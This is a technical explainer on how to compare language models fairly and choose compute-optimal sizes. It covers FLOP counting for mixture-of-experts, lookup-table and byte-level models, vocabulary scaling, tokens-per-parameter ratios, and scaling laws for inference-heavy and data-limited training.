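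In a full-size run, Olmo Hybrid, with 7.0 billion parameters, reached an average loss of 2.14 after 5.5 trillion tokens, while Olmo 3, with 6.8 billion, reached 2.17 after 5.9 trillion. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with 49 percent fewer. Merrill and colleagues report the same percentages as FLOP savings, which assumes that each token takes the same number of FLOPs in both models. This is a reasonable approximation because the models trained at nearly the same speed.

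Replacing attention with Mamba2, a state-space model, worked less well in the same experiments. The pure Mamba2 model was worse than the transformer at most sizes, and at the largest it scored 0.72 bits per byte on a set of test questions, against 0.68 for the transformer (lower is better). A hybrid of Mamba2 and attention beat the transformer at most sizes but was worse at the largest, scoring 0.698 against 0.682.

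Other studies match models on something other than FLOPs. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe. The hybrid, which has 48 billion parameters with 3 billion active per token, did better on every task they tested. This shows that the new layers learn more from the same text, but the two models may have used different amounts of compute.

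*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) instead matches models by training tokens per non-embedding parameter, at ratios from 100 to 1,000. It compares a full-attention transformer with six hybrids in which every second layer uses a mechanism that needs less compute. Full attention uses more FLOPs per token, so it gets more total compute when tokens per parameter are matched. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) holds FLOPs fixed, comparing models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters at five budgets from 2 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 FLOPs.

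Meanwhile, developers have adopted hybrids at the largest scale. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes a Moonshot model that uses the linear attention from Kimi Linear in three of every four attention layers. Moonshot says the model's training is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, measured as improvement for a given amount of compute. That figure also includes the effects of new connections between layers, a sparser selection of active parameters and better training data, so the effect of attention can't be isolated from it.

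## How should models be compared when parameters and FLOPs do not go together?

The 6ND rule works because an ordinary transformer uses every weight to process every token. It does not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which store weights that most tokens never use, or for lookup tables, which add weights that need almost no arithmetic. Using a larger vocabulary or reading raw bytes changes how much text each token represents, so FLOPs per token and loss per token cannot be compared directly across models that differ in this way.

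### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, most blocks contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the token passes only through the few with the highest scores. The total parameters are all the weights the model stores. The active parameters are the weights that a single token uses, which include the attention matrices, the chosen experts and the output head. Training compute depends on the active ones:

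C ≈ 6 × N_active × D

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the counting rules for its database of models, follows the same convention and counts only the connections of the active experts.

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much the two counts can differ. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, activates 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

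| | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 22 | 400 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOPs | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs |

The second column gives the actual training compute, excluding the attention term. Using total parameters makes the figure 18 times too high and moves the model from below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs to well above it.

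DeepSeek-V3's 22 tokens per total parameter is close to Chinchilla's 20 only by coincidence. A dense model trained with the same FLOPs at 20 tokens per parameter would have 165 billion parameters and train on 3.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores four times as many parameters as that model, uses less than a quarter as many per token, and trained on 4.5 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla experiments included no mixture-of-experts models, so they don't show whether 22 tokens per total parameter or 400 per active parameter is a good ratio.

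Nearly all the stored weights are in the experts. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 257 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, with 11.3 billion weights in total, compared with 187 million for attention. The 37 billion active parameters correspond to each token using nine experts per layer, which hold 396 million weights, exactly as many as the ordinary feed-forward part of each of the model's first three layers. The router adds 1.8 million weights per layer, so its FLOPs are negligible.

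### Scaling laws that include sparsity

Sparsity is the share of a model that a token leaves unused. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study from Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured how sparsity changes the best use of a compute budget. They defined it as the share of inactive experts and trained models at seven levels from 0 to 98 percent, with budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOPs. The training text came from RedPajama, an open collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens.

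Their FLOP count per token has the usual attention and output-head terms, but multiplies the feed-forward term by the number of active experts. The simpler estimate 6 × N_active × D stayed close to this count at every sparsity level, and the gap shrank as models grew. They then extended Hoffmann and colleagues' IsoFLOP method by fitting loss at each FLOP budget as a function of both total model size and sparsity, rather than size alone.

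With no limit on total size, sparser models always had a lower loss. As sparsity rose, the best total size grew and the best active size shrank, so sparser models had more capacity and could also train on more tokens for the same compute.

The result changes when the total number of parameters is fixed, for example because memory is limited. The best sparsity then rises with model size. Up to about 500 million total parameters, a dense model was best at most compute budgets. More compute lowered the best sparsity, because a small model with a large budget has already trained on plenty of text and benefits more from using extra weights on each token. One line in the paper's discussion reverses this last trend, but the main text and appendix both report it as described here.

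Abnar and colleagues also fitted a formula. With q as the share of experts that are active and N as total parameters, it is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + u/q^λ + v/(q^δ × N^γ)

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula. The fitted δ and γ in the last term are both 0.16, so that term depends on q × N, which is roughly the number of active parameters. The formula therefore has separate penalties for too few total parameters, too few tokens and too few active parameters.

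The formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but only 68 percent in the runs at 98 percent sparsity, which Abnar and colleagues had held out as a test. It is least reliable at the sparsity levels it predicts are best.

On most tasks, the loss predicted the test score whatever the sparsity, but on reading comprehension, denser models scored higher than sparser ones with the same loss.

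Later studies also find that sparser models do better at equal FLOPs. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) varied the number of experts from 2 to 256 and kept the number of active experts fixed. The lowest share of active experts, 0.8 percent, gave the lowest loss at every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and the advantage over dense models grew with compute. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proposes a formula that treats tokens, total parameters, active parameters, expert size and sparsity as separate inputs. The formula fits the paper's own runs better than the one from Abnar and colleagues.

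Sparsity also affects how active FLOPs should be divided between experts and attention. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) fits the best ratio of expert FLOPs to attention FLOPs as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.24 for dense models and about 0.15 when a tenth of the experts are active. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore triples the best ratio for dense models and doubles it for the sparse ones.

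### What model FLOPs leave out

If a comparison doesn't count unused weights, the best model has as many of them as possible. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) investigated what happens when they are counted. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. Their formula has the same form as the one from Abnar and colleagues, plus a term for how finely the feed-forward part is split into experts. Smaller experts lowered the loss up to a split of four, but any gain beyond that was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

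At a fixed number of model FLOPs, the best sparsity was again the highest in the data, about 98 percent. But very sparse models use processors less efficiently, because tokens must travel between the machines that hold different experts. Sarkar and colleagues therefore replaced the FLOP budget with the FLOPs that a real cluster can deliver. This is similar to the European Commission's hardware method, but they estimated the share of peak speed reached separately for each design. On four servers with Nvidia B200 processors running for five days, models above 96 percent sparsity could not complete the planned 3.3 × 10^21 FLOPs. With the hardware budget fixed instead, the lowest predicted loss was at a sparsity below the maximum, and it was 0.031 nats lower than at the maximum. In test runs with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of the models reversed when they were plotted against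 hardware compute instead of model FLOPs.

λ has opposite signs in the two formulas. In the fit by Abnar and colleagues, λ is −0.17, so the term u/q^λ lowers the loss as models become sparser. In the Amazon fit, λ is +0.12, so the same term raises the loss. Sarkar and colleagues report that their data determine λ only in combination with other constants. The finding that sparsity helps at equal FLOPs therefore has better support than either study's explanation for it.

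### Lookup tables

An embedding table is the extreme case of unused weights, since each token uses only one row. Several recent models also have such tables inside the transformer.

In nanochat, which has such a table at every other layer, the model scales the row with a small learned gate and adds it to the values in attention. Wang says these value embeddings make up 55 percent or more of the parameters, but that does not match the dimensions in the same account. Twelve tables of 32,768 rows and 1,536 columns have 604 million weights. If the 24 layers have standard blocks, the whole model has about 1.38 billion weights, and the tables make up 44 percent of them. Counting six FLOPs for every weight in the model would give 8.3 billion per token, but the weights used in matrix products need only 4.4 billion.

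The evidence that the tables help comes from Karpathy's experiment log. According to Wang, every attempt to shrink them made the model worse, but Wang gives no losses at equal FLOPs. Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 model family for phones, uses per-layer embeddings in a similar way. Its two sizes have about 5 and 8 billion parameters but need only about as much fast memory as ordinary models with 2 and 4 billion, because the tables can stay in slower memory. This memory saving doesn't show how the tables affect the loss at equal FLOPs.

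DeepSeek ran the most careful comparison in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which added a module called Engram that looks up the last two or three tokens as a group. A hash function converts the group into fixed row numbers in a table of vectors. A gate then compares the retrieved vector with the model's current state and reduces the vector's influence if it does not fit the context.

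To keep the comparison fair, Cheng and colleagues fixed both total and active parameters and moved inactive weights from experts to the table. At 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, with 9.9 billion total and 993 million active parameters, the loss was 1.725 with experts only and 1.711 with about a fifth of the inactive weights in the table. The loss rose again when they moved much more. At a third of the compute, the best share was also 20 to 25 percent.

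They then trained four larger models on the same 262 billion tokens, all with 3.8 billion active parameters:

| Model | Total parameters | Validation loss | MMLU, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.1 billion | 1.768 | 48.6 |
| Experts only | 26.7 billion | 1.634 | 57.4 |
| Experts and table | 26.7 billion | 1.622 | 60.4 |
| Experts and larger table | 39.5 billion | 1.610 | 60.6 |

Adding experts lowered the loss by 0.134 nats at equal FLOPs. Replacing some of the experts with a table lowered it by a further 0.012, about a tenth as much. The larger table doubled that second gain but added 12.8 billion parameters, so the last row matches the others in FLOPs but not in parameters.

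Tables also have a practical advantage over experts. The input text alone determines which rows the model uses, so during use a program can fetch them from ordinary memory ahead of time. Cheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3 percent with a table of 100 billion parameters. A program can't know a token's experts in advance, because they depend on the model's intermediate results.

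### Vocabulary size

A larger vocabulary takes more FLOPs per token, since the output head takes 6Vd FLOPs, but it also splits the same text into fewer tokens. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000 entries, and Llama 3's has 128,000. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first averages 3.7 bytes per token and the second 4.4. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, the larger head adds about 6 percent to the FLOPs per token, but each token covers 19 percent more text, so the FLOPs per byte fall by about 11 percent.

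The loss per token hides this gain. A longer token contains more information and is harder to predict, so the loss per token usually rises with the vocabulary even if the model predicts the text equally well. The common remedy is bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Suppose two models both have a loss of 2.0 nats per token, one with Llama 2's tokenizer and the other with Llama 3's. The first has a loss of 0.78 bits per byte and the second 0.66, so the second is the better model.

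Tao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024), studied which vocabulary is best for a given budget. They trained models with 33 million to 1.13 billion non-embedding parameters and vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. They measured training data in characters and wrote compute as

C ≈ 6 × (N_blocks + Vd) × H × f(V)

where H is the number of characters and f(V) is the number of tokens per character. For the loss, they subtracted the loss of a model that knows only how often each token occurs. They found that this normalised loss moved together with the loss per character.

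At each budget, the loss first fell and then rose as the vocabulary grew. Small vocabularies waste compute on extra tokens, while very large ones contain many rare tokens that the model sees too seldom to learn. The best allocation followed

N_blocks ∝ C^0.50, Vd ∝ C^0.42 and H ∝ C^0.50

where Tao and colleagues had set the first and last exponents equal in advance. Since the width also grows with the model, the best number of tokens in the vocabulary grows only with roughly the square root of model size. Their constants give about 80 characters per non-embedding parameter. At four characters per token, this is Chinchilla's ratio of 20.

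Their three methods give a recommended vocabulary of 60,000 to 67,000 tokens for a model with 7 billion non-embedding parameters and 212,000 to 231,000 for one with 70 billion. Llama 2 used 32,000 at both sizes. The predictions for larger models are doubtful because the fitted f(V) reaches its minimum at about 231,000 tokens and then rises, which would mean that a larger vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens. The vocabularies recommended for 300 billion parameters, 356,000 to 389,000, are above that minimum.

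The direct tests used models of about 3 billion parameters. At each of three budgets, Tao and colleagues compared the usual 32,000 tokens with their predicted best size, using equal FLOPs:

| Budget (FLOPs) | Predicted vocabulary | Average score, 32,000 tokens | Average score, predicted vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 × 10^20 | 24,000 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| 1.2 × 10^21 | 35,000 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| 2.3 × 10^21 | 43,000 | 50.3 | 51.6 |

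The scores are averages over seven question-answering tasks. The predicted size scored highest each time, including when it was smaller than the usual size. But the gains of 0.6 to 1.3 points are about as large as the statistical error on a single task, so the tests support the direction more strongly than the exact sizes.

### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has only 256 possible inputs and outputs, so its output head is tiny. But English text has about four times as many bytes as tokens, and running a full transformer on every byte would take far too much compute. The Byte Latent Transformer, from Meta, groups bytes into patches and runs its large transformer once per patch. A small encoder turns bytes into patches, and a small decoder turns patches back into bytes.

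A separate small model of 100 million parameters decides where patches begin. It predicts each next byte, and a new patch starts where its uncertainty is high, typically at the first letter of an unpredictable word. The main transformer therefore runs more often where the text is hard to predict. Pagnoni and colleagues count compute per byte:

FLOPs per byte = FLOPs of the large transformer per patch / bytes per patch + FLOPs of the encoder and decoder per byte

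*Byte Latent Transformer: Patches Scale Better Than Tokens* compares models by FLOPs per byte. It largely follows the formulas from Hoffmann and colleagues but counts the embedding lookup as zero FLOPs. For a model that reads tokens, FLOPs per byte is the FLOPs per token divided by the bytes per token.

Pagnoni and colleagues compared byte-level models with transformers that used Llama 3's tokenizer, at sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters, training each pair on the same text. The byte-level models matched or beat the token models in bits per byte. In a longer run with equal training FLOPs, an 8-billion-parameter byte model averaged 61.1 percent on seven tasks, and the token model averaged 60.0 percent. For that result, they tested the byte model with shorter patches than they used in training, which increased its compute per answer.

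Longer patches save compute but lose some quality at small scale. With 8-byte patches, the model uses about half as many FLOPs at inference as a model with Llama 2's tokenizer. It was clearly worse than that model at 1 billion parameters but better at 7 billion.

Pagnoni and colleagues also used the saved FLOPs for a larger model. At 2.1 × 10^9 FLOPs per byte at inference, a token model with Llama 3's tokenizer has 3.9 billion parameters, and a byte model with 8-byte patches has 6.6 billion. The byte models overtook the token models after about a trillion bytes of training text, 2.5 times the compute-optimal amount. Smaller byte models, at 3.1 × 10^8 FLOPs per byte, needed three times the compute-optimal amount. Which design looks better therefore depends on how far past the compute-optimal point the developer trains.

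### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Give total and active parameters, and take FLOPs from the active ones.** For DeepSeek-V3, the wrong choice changes training compute 18-fold.
2. **Define sparsity.** DeepSeek-V3 is 96.5 percent sparse by the share of unused experts, as Abnar and colleagues count, and 94.5 percent by the share of unused parameters, as Sarkar and colleagues do.
3. **Fix a second resource as well as FLOPs.** Total parameters or hardware time will do. With only FLOPs fixed, the sparsest mixture-of-experts model in the experiment tends to win.
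4. **Count lookup tables as parameters but not as matrix products.** The fairest Engram comparison held both total and active parameters fixed, so the table had to replace experts.
5. **Divide both loss and FLOPs by bytes or characters.** Two models with Llama 2's and Llama 3's tokenizers can have the same loss per token and still differ by 19 percent in bits per byte.
6. **Match the context in bytes.** Pagnoni and colleagues shortened the sequences for models with longer patches, so that every model saw the same amount of earlier text.
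7. **Include helper models.** The FLOP formula for the Byte Latent Transformer omits the small model that places the patches. Running it once over the training text would add about 2 percent to the compute of an 8-billion-parameter model, but about 15 percent at 1 billion.
8. **Compare at several budgets.** The model with 8-byte patches lost to Llama 2's tokenizer at 1 billion parameters and beat it at 7 billion.

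## How many tokens per parameter should a model get now?

An ordinary transformer that trains once on fresh web text needs roughly 10 to 25 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from its training compute. Most measurements since 2022 fall in this range when the parameter count N includes the blocks and one vocabulary matrix. Developers often have reasons to go far outside this range. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter because a small model takes less compute to use. Researchers at Cornell University had only 500 million tokens of text, and their best model had more parameters than training tokens, even counting repeats.

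### What sets the ratio

Dividing D_opt by N_opt from the Chinchilla surface gives the ratio directly:

D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), regardless of compute. The measured exponents are close to one third, so the ratio is roughly the cube of B/A. A ratio of 20 means B is about 2.7 times A. Lowering B by 10 percent lowers the ratio by 27 percent, and lowering B by 21 percent roughly halves it.

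B sets the size of the penalty for limited training text. Cleaner text or a better optimiser can lower B, because the model then learns more from each token. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter came from DeepMind's text, optimiser and architecture in 2022, and the formula doesn't fix it at that value.

If α and β differ, the ratio of tokens to parameters also changes with compute. An appendix of *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* collects published growth exponents, and the last column here is derived from them.

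| Model and training data | a (model size) | b (training tokens) | Change in the ratio per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo transformer, web text | 0.458 | 0.542 | × 1.21 |
| Olmo, Gated DeltaNet only, web text | 0.554 | 0.446 | × 0.78 |
| Transformer in a study of xLSTM (a recurrent design), web text | 0.575 | 0.424 | × 0.71 |
| DeepSeek, its own later dataset | 0.524 | 0.476 | × 0.90 |
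| Transformer, audio mixed with text | 0.367 | 0.579 | × 1.63 |
| Masked model, protein sequences | 0.776 | 0.230 | × 0.28 |

As compute grows, the optimal number of tokens per parameter changes in opposite directions for the two transformers trained on web text. If both start at 20, a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute brings the ratio to 53 with the Olmo exponents and 3.5 with those from the xLSTM study. A measured ratio is therefore most trustworthy near the compute where it was measured.

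### Ratios measured in nanochat and elsewhere

The best-known recent measurement comes from Karpathy's nanochat. The write-up, quoted by Kostov (2026) in *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)*, treats a language model as one of a family controlled by a single setting, the compute to spend. The ratio of tokens to parameters has to hold across the family for small runs to predict a large one.

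The sweep used four budgets from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs and models of 8 to 20 layers, according to Mintlify's *scaling laws*, a page of generated documentation. Karpathy announced on 7 January 2026 that both growth exponents were about 0.5 and the ratio was 8 tokens per parameter, according to Blockchain News' *nanochat miniseries v1 scaling laws and compute optimal llms*. The training script has since used a default of 10.5. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy's notes on the fastest runs, describes that value as compute-optimal under the current measurements.

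Some or all of the rise from 8 to 10.5 may come from a change in what N includes. The default multiplies 10.5 by the number of weights in the blocks and output head, leaving out the embedding table. An earlier 32-layer model seems to have used a count that included the table, since Wang lists 1.88 billion parameters and 37.6 billion tokens for it, a ratio of exactly 20. If the January sweep used that older count, leaving out the table would raise its ratio from 8 to between about 9 and 11 for models of 12 to 20 layers.

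The lookup tables inside the model make the choice of N matter even more. *d12 optimized 286m seed1*, a model page on Hugging Face, lists total parameters for three sizes. For the same models and the same number of training tokens, the default of 10.5 becomes:

| Layers | Total parameters | Ratio, blocks only | Ratio, blocks and output head | Ratio, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 286 million | 13.6 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
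| 16 | 537 million | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 897 million | 11.6 | 10.5 | 5.1 |

Counting does not explain the gap between 10.5 and 20, because the Chinchilla parameter counts also include one vocabulary matrix. Wang suggests that nanochat's small scale explains it, with the ratio falling as compute falls, from 20 at Chinchilla's scale to about 8 at nanochat's. But the published surface gives about 60 at Chinchilla's scale, and 18 to 32 at nanochat's budgets, depending on how the constants are rounded. The surface refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 25 at nanochat's budgets. At those budgets, both surfaces predict a ratio at least 1.7 times the one Karpathy measured.

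Differences in the training recipe are the more likely causes. Karpathy trained on the educational web pages of FineWeb-EDU, updated the weight matrices with Muon, a newer optimiser than DeepMind's AdamW, and gave the models lookup tables. By the cube rule, these changes together would need to lower B/A by only 19 percent to bring the ratio from 20 to 10.5. The sweep cannot separate their individual effects.

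The placement of the runs may also have affected the result. At 10^19 FLOPs and a ratio of 10.5, the best model has about 375 million parameters by this count. Only the 20-layer model, with 435 million, is larger, so nearly all the runs used smaller models and more tokens than the optimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* lists Karpathy's write-up among tutorials for the parabola method, which overestimates the best token count when most runs have too many tokens. The true ratio could therefore be somewhat below 10.5.

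Other measurements are spread over a similar range, and each has its own N:

| Measurement | What N includes | Compute (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, Approach 1 (2022) | Blocks and one vocabulary matrix | extrapolated to 5.76 × 10^23 | 22 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | The same | extrapolated to 5.76 × 10^23 | 18 |
| Porian and colleagues (2024), RefinedWeb | Blocks and output head | up to 2.56 × 10^19 | 14 to 16 |
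| nanochat (2026) | Blocks and output head | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10.5 |
| Spiking models of Saunders and colleagues (2026) | All parameters | 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 | 6.7, falling to 3.8 |

The last row is the least comparable because the spiking models are not transformers and two vocabulary matrices inflate their N. A developer with a new dataset or optimiser has good reason to run a small sweep, though a moderate error in the ratio wastes little compute.

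### Adding the compute of use

Hoffmann and colleagues minimised only the compute used in training. A finished model also uses about 2N FLOPs, one forward pass, for every token it processes. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) included this compute as well. For a given model quality and expected demand, they found the number of parameters and training tokens that minimised total FLOPs, and the number that minimised total cost in money.

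In FLOPs, if the model will process I tokens over its lifetime, the problem is to

minimise 6ND + 2NI subject to loss(N, D) = target.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that differs from the Chinchilla one by a single factor:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + I/(3D))

If the model is never used after training (I = 0), the factor is one. As I grows, the size penalty on the left must exceed its previous share, so the best model is smaller and trains on more text. The table applies this to the refitted surface. All three models in it have the same predicted loss, that of the best 72-billion-parameter model for Gopher's budget.

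| Tokens processed in use | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs | Total compute saved against the 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 5.8 × 10^23 | |
| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 2.0 trillion | 41 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 6 percent |
| 20 trillion | 29 billion | 5.2 trillion | 180 | 9.1 × 10^23 | 40 percent |

Sardana and colleagues advise training smaller models for longer when a developer expects about a billion requests. At 2,000 tokens per request, that demand corresponds to the second row. The saving there is modest, but the model is 30 percent smaller and needs proportionally less memory.

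The last row is probably too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality was still improving at that ratio. But scaling laws fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens helped. Most of the Chinchilla runs have ordinary ratios, so the best model for heavy use is larger than this surface predicts.

### Training far past the optimum

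Meta had different goals for different sizes of Llama 3. The tutorial *Scaling laws* quotes the Llama 3 paper as saying that the flagship is of "approximately compute-optimal size", while the smaller models trained for much longer than is compute-optimal. The 6ND rule gives 15.6 trillion training tokens for the 405-billion-parameter flagship, or 39 per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on over 15 trillion, or about 1,875 per parameter.

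Training the small model took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. By a rough estimate from the refitted surface, a compute-optimal run could have reached the same loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, but with 34 billion parameters. Meta therefore used 5.5 times the compute to get a model about a quarter of the size. The smaller model needs 5.2 × 10^10 fewer FLOPs for each token it processes after training, so its total compute, including training, becomes lower after about 11 trillion tokens. When people run openly released models on their own machines, the saving goes to them rather than to Meta.

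*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* says that small and medium production models are typically overtrained on purpose, while the largest are still often trained near the compute-optimal point. Most of the effort spent measuring the optimal ratio therefore serves a few very large runs.

For everyone else, the practical question is whether a scaling law can predict the loss of an overtrained model. The Chinchilla formula gives a simple answer when α and β are equal. If every model in a series trains at the same ratio r, then D = rN, C = 6rN², and

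loss − E = (A + B/r^α) × (C/(6r))^(−α/2)

At any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the reducible loss falls as C^(−α/2), where C is training compute. On logarithmic axes, models trained on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal therefore form a straight line parallel to the compute-optimal one and somewhat above it. In experiments with 104 models trained on three datasets, the exponent stayed about the same as the ratio rose, and only the constant in front changed. A few small overtrained models are therefore enough to predict the loss of a larger one trained at the same ratio.

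The height of the line shows the penalty for training away from the optimum. With an exponent of one third and an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, training at 200 raises the reducible loss by 7 percent for the same compute, and matching the loss at the optimum would take 1.5 times the compute. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the loss is 31 percent higher and matching it would take 5 times the compute.

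*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) proposes a scaling law that also accounts for the model's shape. In tests with fits to only six runs, the new law predicted losses to within 0.72 percent, while the Chinchilla formula was off by 11.8 to 13.4 percent. The new law lost this accuracy when the researchers fitted it only to runs at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, and they concluded that the fit must include data from overtrained models.

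### When there is too little text

The calculations so far assume an unlimited supply of new tokens, which is often false for mathematics, code and languages with little written text. Developers can repeat text, but as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, D in the Chinchilla formula counts new and repeated tokens alike. The formula therefore predicts the same loss for one pass through a trillion tokens as for a hundred passes through ten billion.

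An earlier correction by Muennighoff and colleagues, from 2023, replaced D with a smaller effective number. With U unique tokens and R repeats after the first pass, it is

U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where R* is a fitted constant. The first repeats count almost as much as new text and later ones count for less, up to a ceiling of U × (1 + R*). The predicted loss can level off but never rise. Real models do get worse when they repeat text too often, because they begin to memorise it.

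Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the damage. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-pass runs, used it to predict the other runs as if every token were new, and examined the difference between prediction and result. The difference grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The simplest of their three formulas adds one term with one new constant, P:

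loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P × R × N/U

A repeated token still reduces the data penalty, but it also adds a separate overfitting penalty. The fullest version has four new constants, which let the overfitting penalty grow faster than linearly with both R and model size.

The term rises with N, so one might expect the formula to recommend smaller models. At a fixed compute budget it does the reverse. The budget fixes N × U × (1+R) at C/6, and therefore

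R × N/U = C/(6U²) − N/U

With the same compute, a larger model trains on fewer repeats of the text, so overfitting does less harm. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each law recommended for the same text and compute. The ratios in the fifth column are calculated from their numbers and include repeated tokens.

| Unique tokens and compute | Law | Parameters | Passes | Tokens per parameter | Perplexity |
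|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 10.7 | 25.31 |
| | Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 3.5 | 23.91 |
| | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 1.8 | 22.90 |
| 500 million, 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 10.3 | 18.95 |
| | Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million | 6 | 5.5 | 18.65 |
| | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 3.6 | 18.48 |
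| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 7.1 | 20.44 |
| | Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 3.7 | 19.34 |
| | Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.7 | 17.73 |

The new law's choice had the lowest perplexity in all three comparisons and did best on average over 19 language tasks. With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute raised the perplexity of the model Chinchilla recommends from 18.95 to 20.44. The same extra compute helped when it was used to train a model three times larger with fewer passes over the data.

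Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, also limits overfitting. Raising it to ten times the standard setting lowered the overfitting constant by about 70 percent. The best number of passes over the data therefore holds only for one training recipe, much like the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

How researchers set the compute budget matters too. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) mentions a concurrent study in which larger models did best with slightly more repetition, but all the models in that study had the same number of tokens per parameter, so the larger ones also had more compute. Lovelace and colleagues compared models at equal compute. Their largest model had 2.2 billion parameters, and nobody has tested the advice at the scale of the largest current models.

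### The fewest FLOPs and the fewest hours

An exact FLOP count measures arithmetic, but a developer pays for processor time. The count leaves out what fraction of peak speed the processors reach, how long they wait for data from memory, and how many bits each number has. For mixture-of-experts models, Sarkar and colleagues found that using hardware compute instead of model FLOPs reversed the ranking of their designs. The records in nanochat's speed competition show a similar effect for an almost ordinary transformer.

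Competitors try to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests, in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 processors. OpenAI's GPT-2 run took a week in 2019 and cost about $43,000. The first record run cost $73, according to Karpathy's write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*. The token counts in the table follow from the ratios and the models' dimensions.

| Run in 2026 | Layers | Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Hours | Main change |
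|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 24 | 12 | 8.8 billion | 3.04 | First record |
| 2 February | 26 | 8.5 | 7.8 billion | 2.91 | 8-bit numbers |
| 5 February | 26 | 8.25 | 7.6 billion | 2.76 | Batches twice as large |
| 3 March | 24 | 9.5 | 6.9 billion | 2.02 | New training text (ClimbMix) |
| 9 March | 24 | 8.7 | 6.3 billion | 1.80 | Improvements found by an AI research agent |

The first run took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. The same formula gives 4.8 × 10^19 for the second, which is 11 percent more, yet the second run finished 4 percent sooner and had a slightly lower loss. It was faster because most of its matrix products used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, though both count the same in a FLOP total. The lower precision made each training step a little less accurate but much faster. The processors completed 4.6 × 10^15 FLOPs per second, compared with 4.0 × 10^15 in the first run.

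Memory also limits training. The 26-layer model did not fit in memory with the usual 32 sequences per processor, so each processor handled two groups of 16 before every update. The lookup tables need almost no FLOPs, but the processors must still store and fetch their rows. Wang notes that a scaling law based on FLOPs does not capture this.

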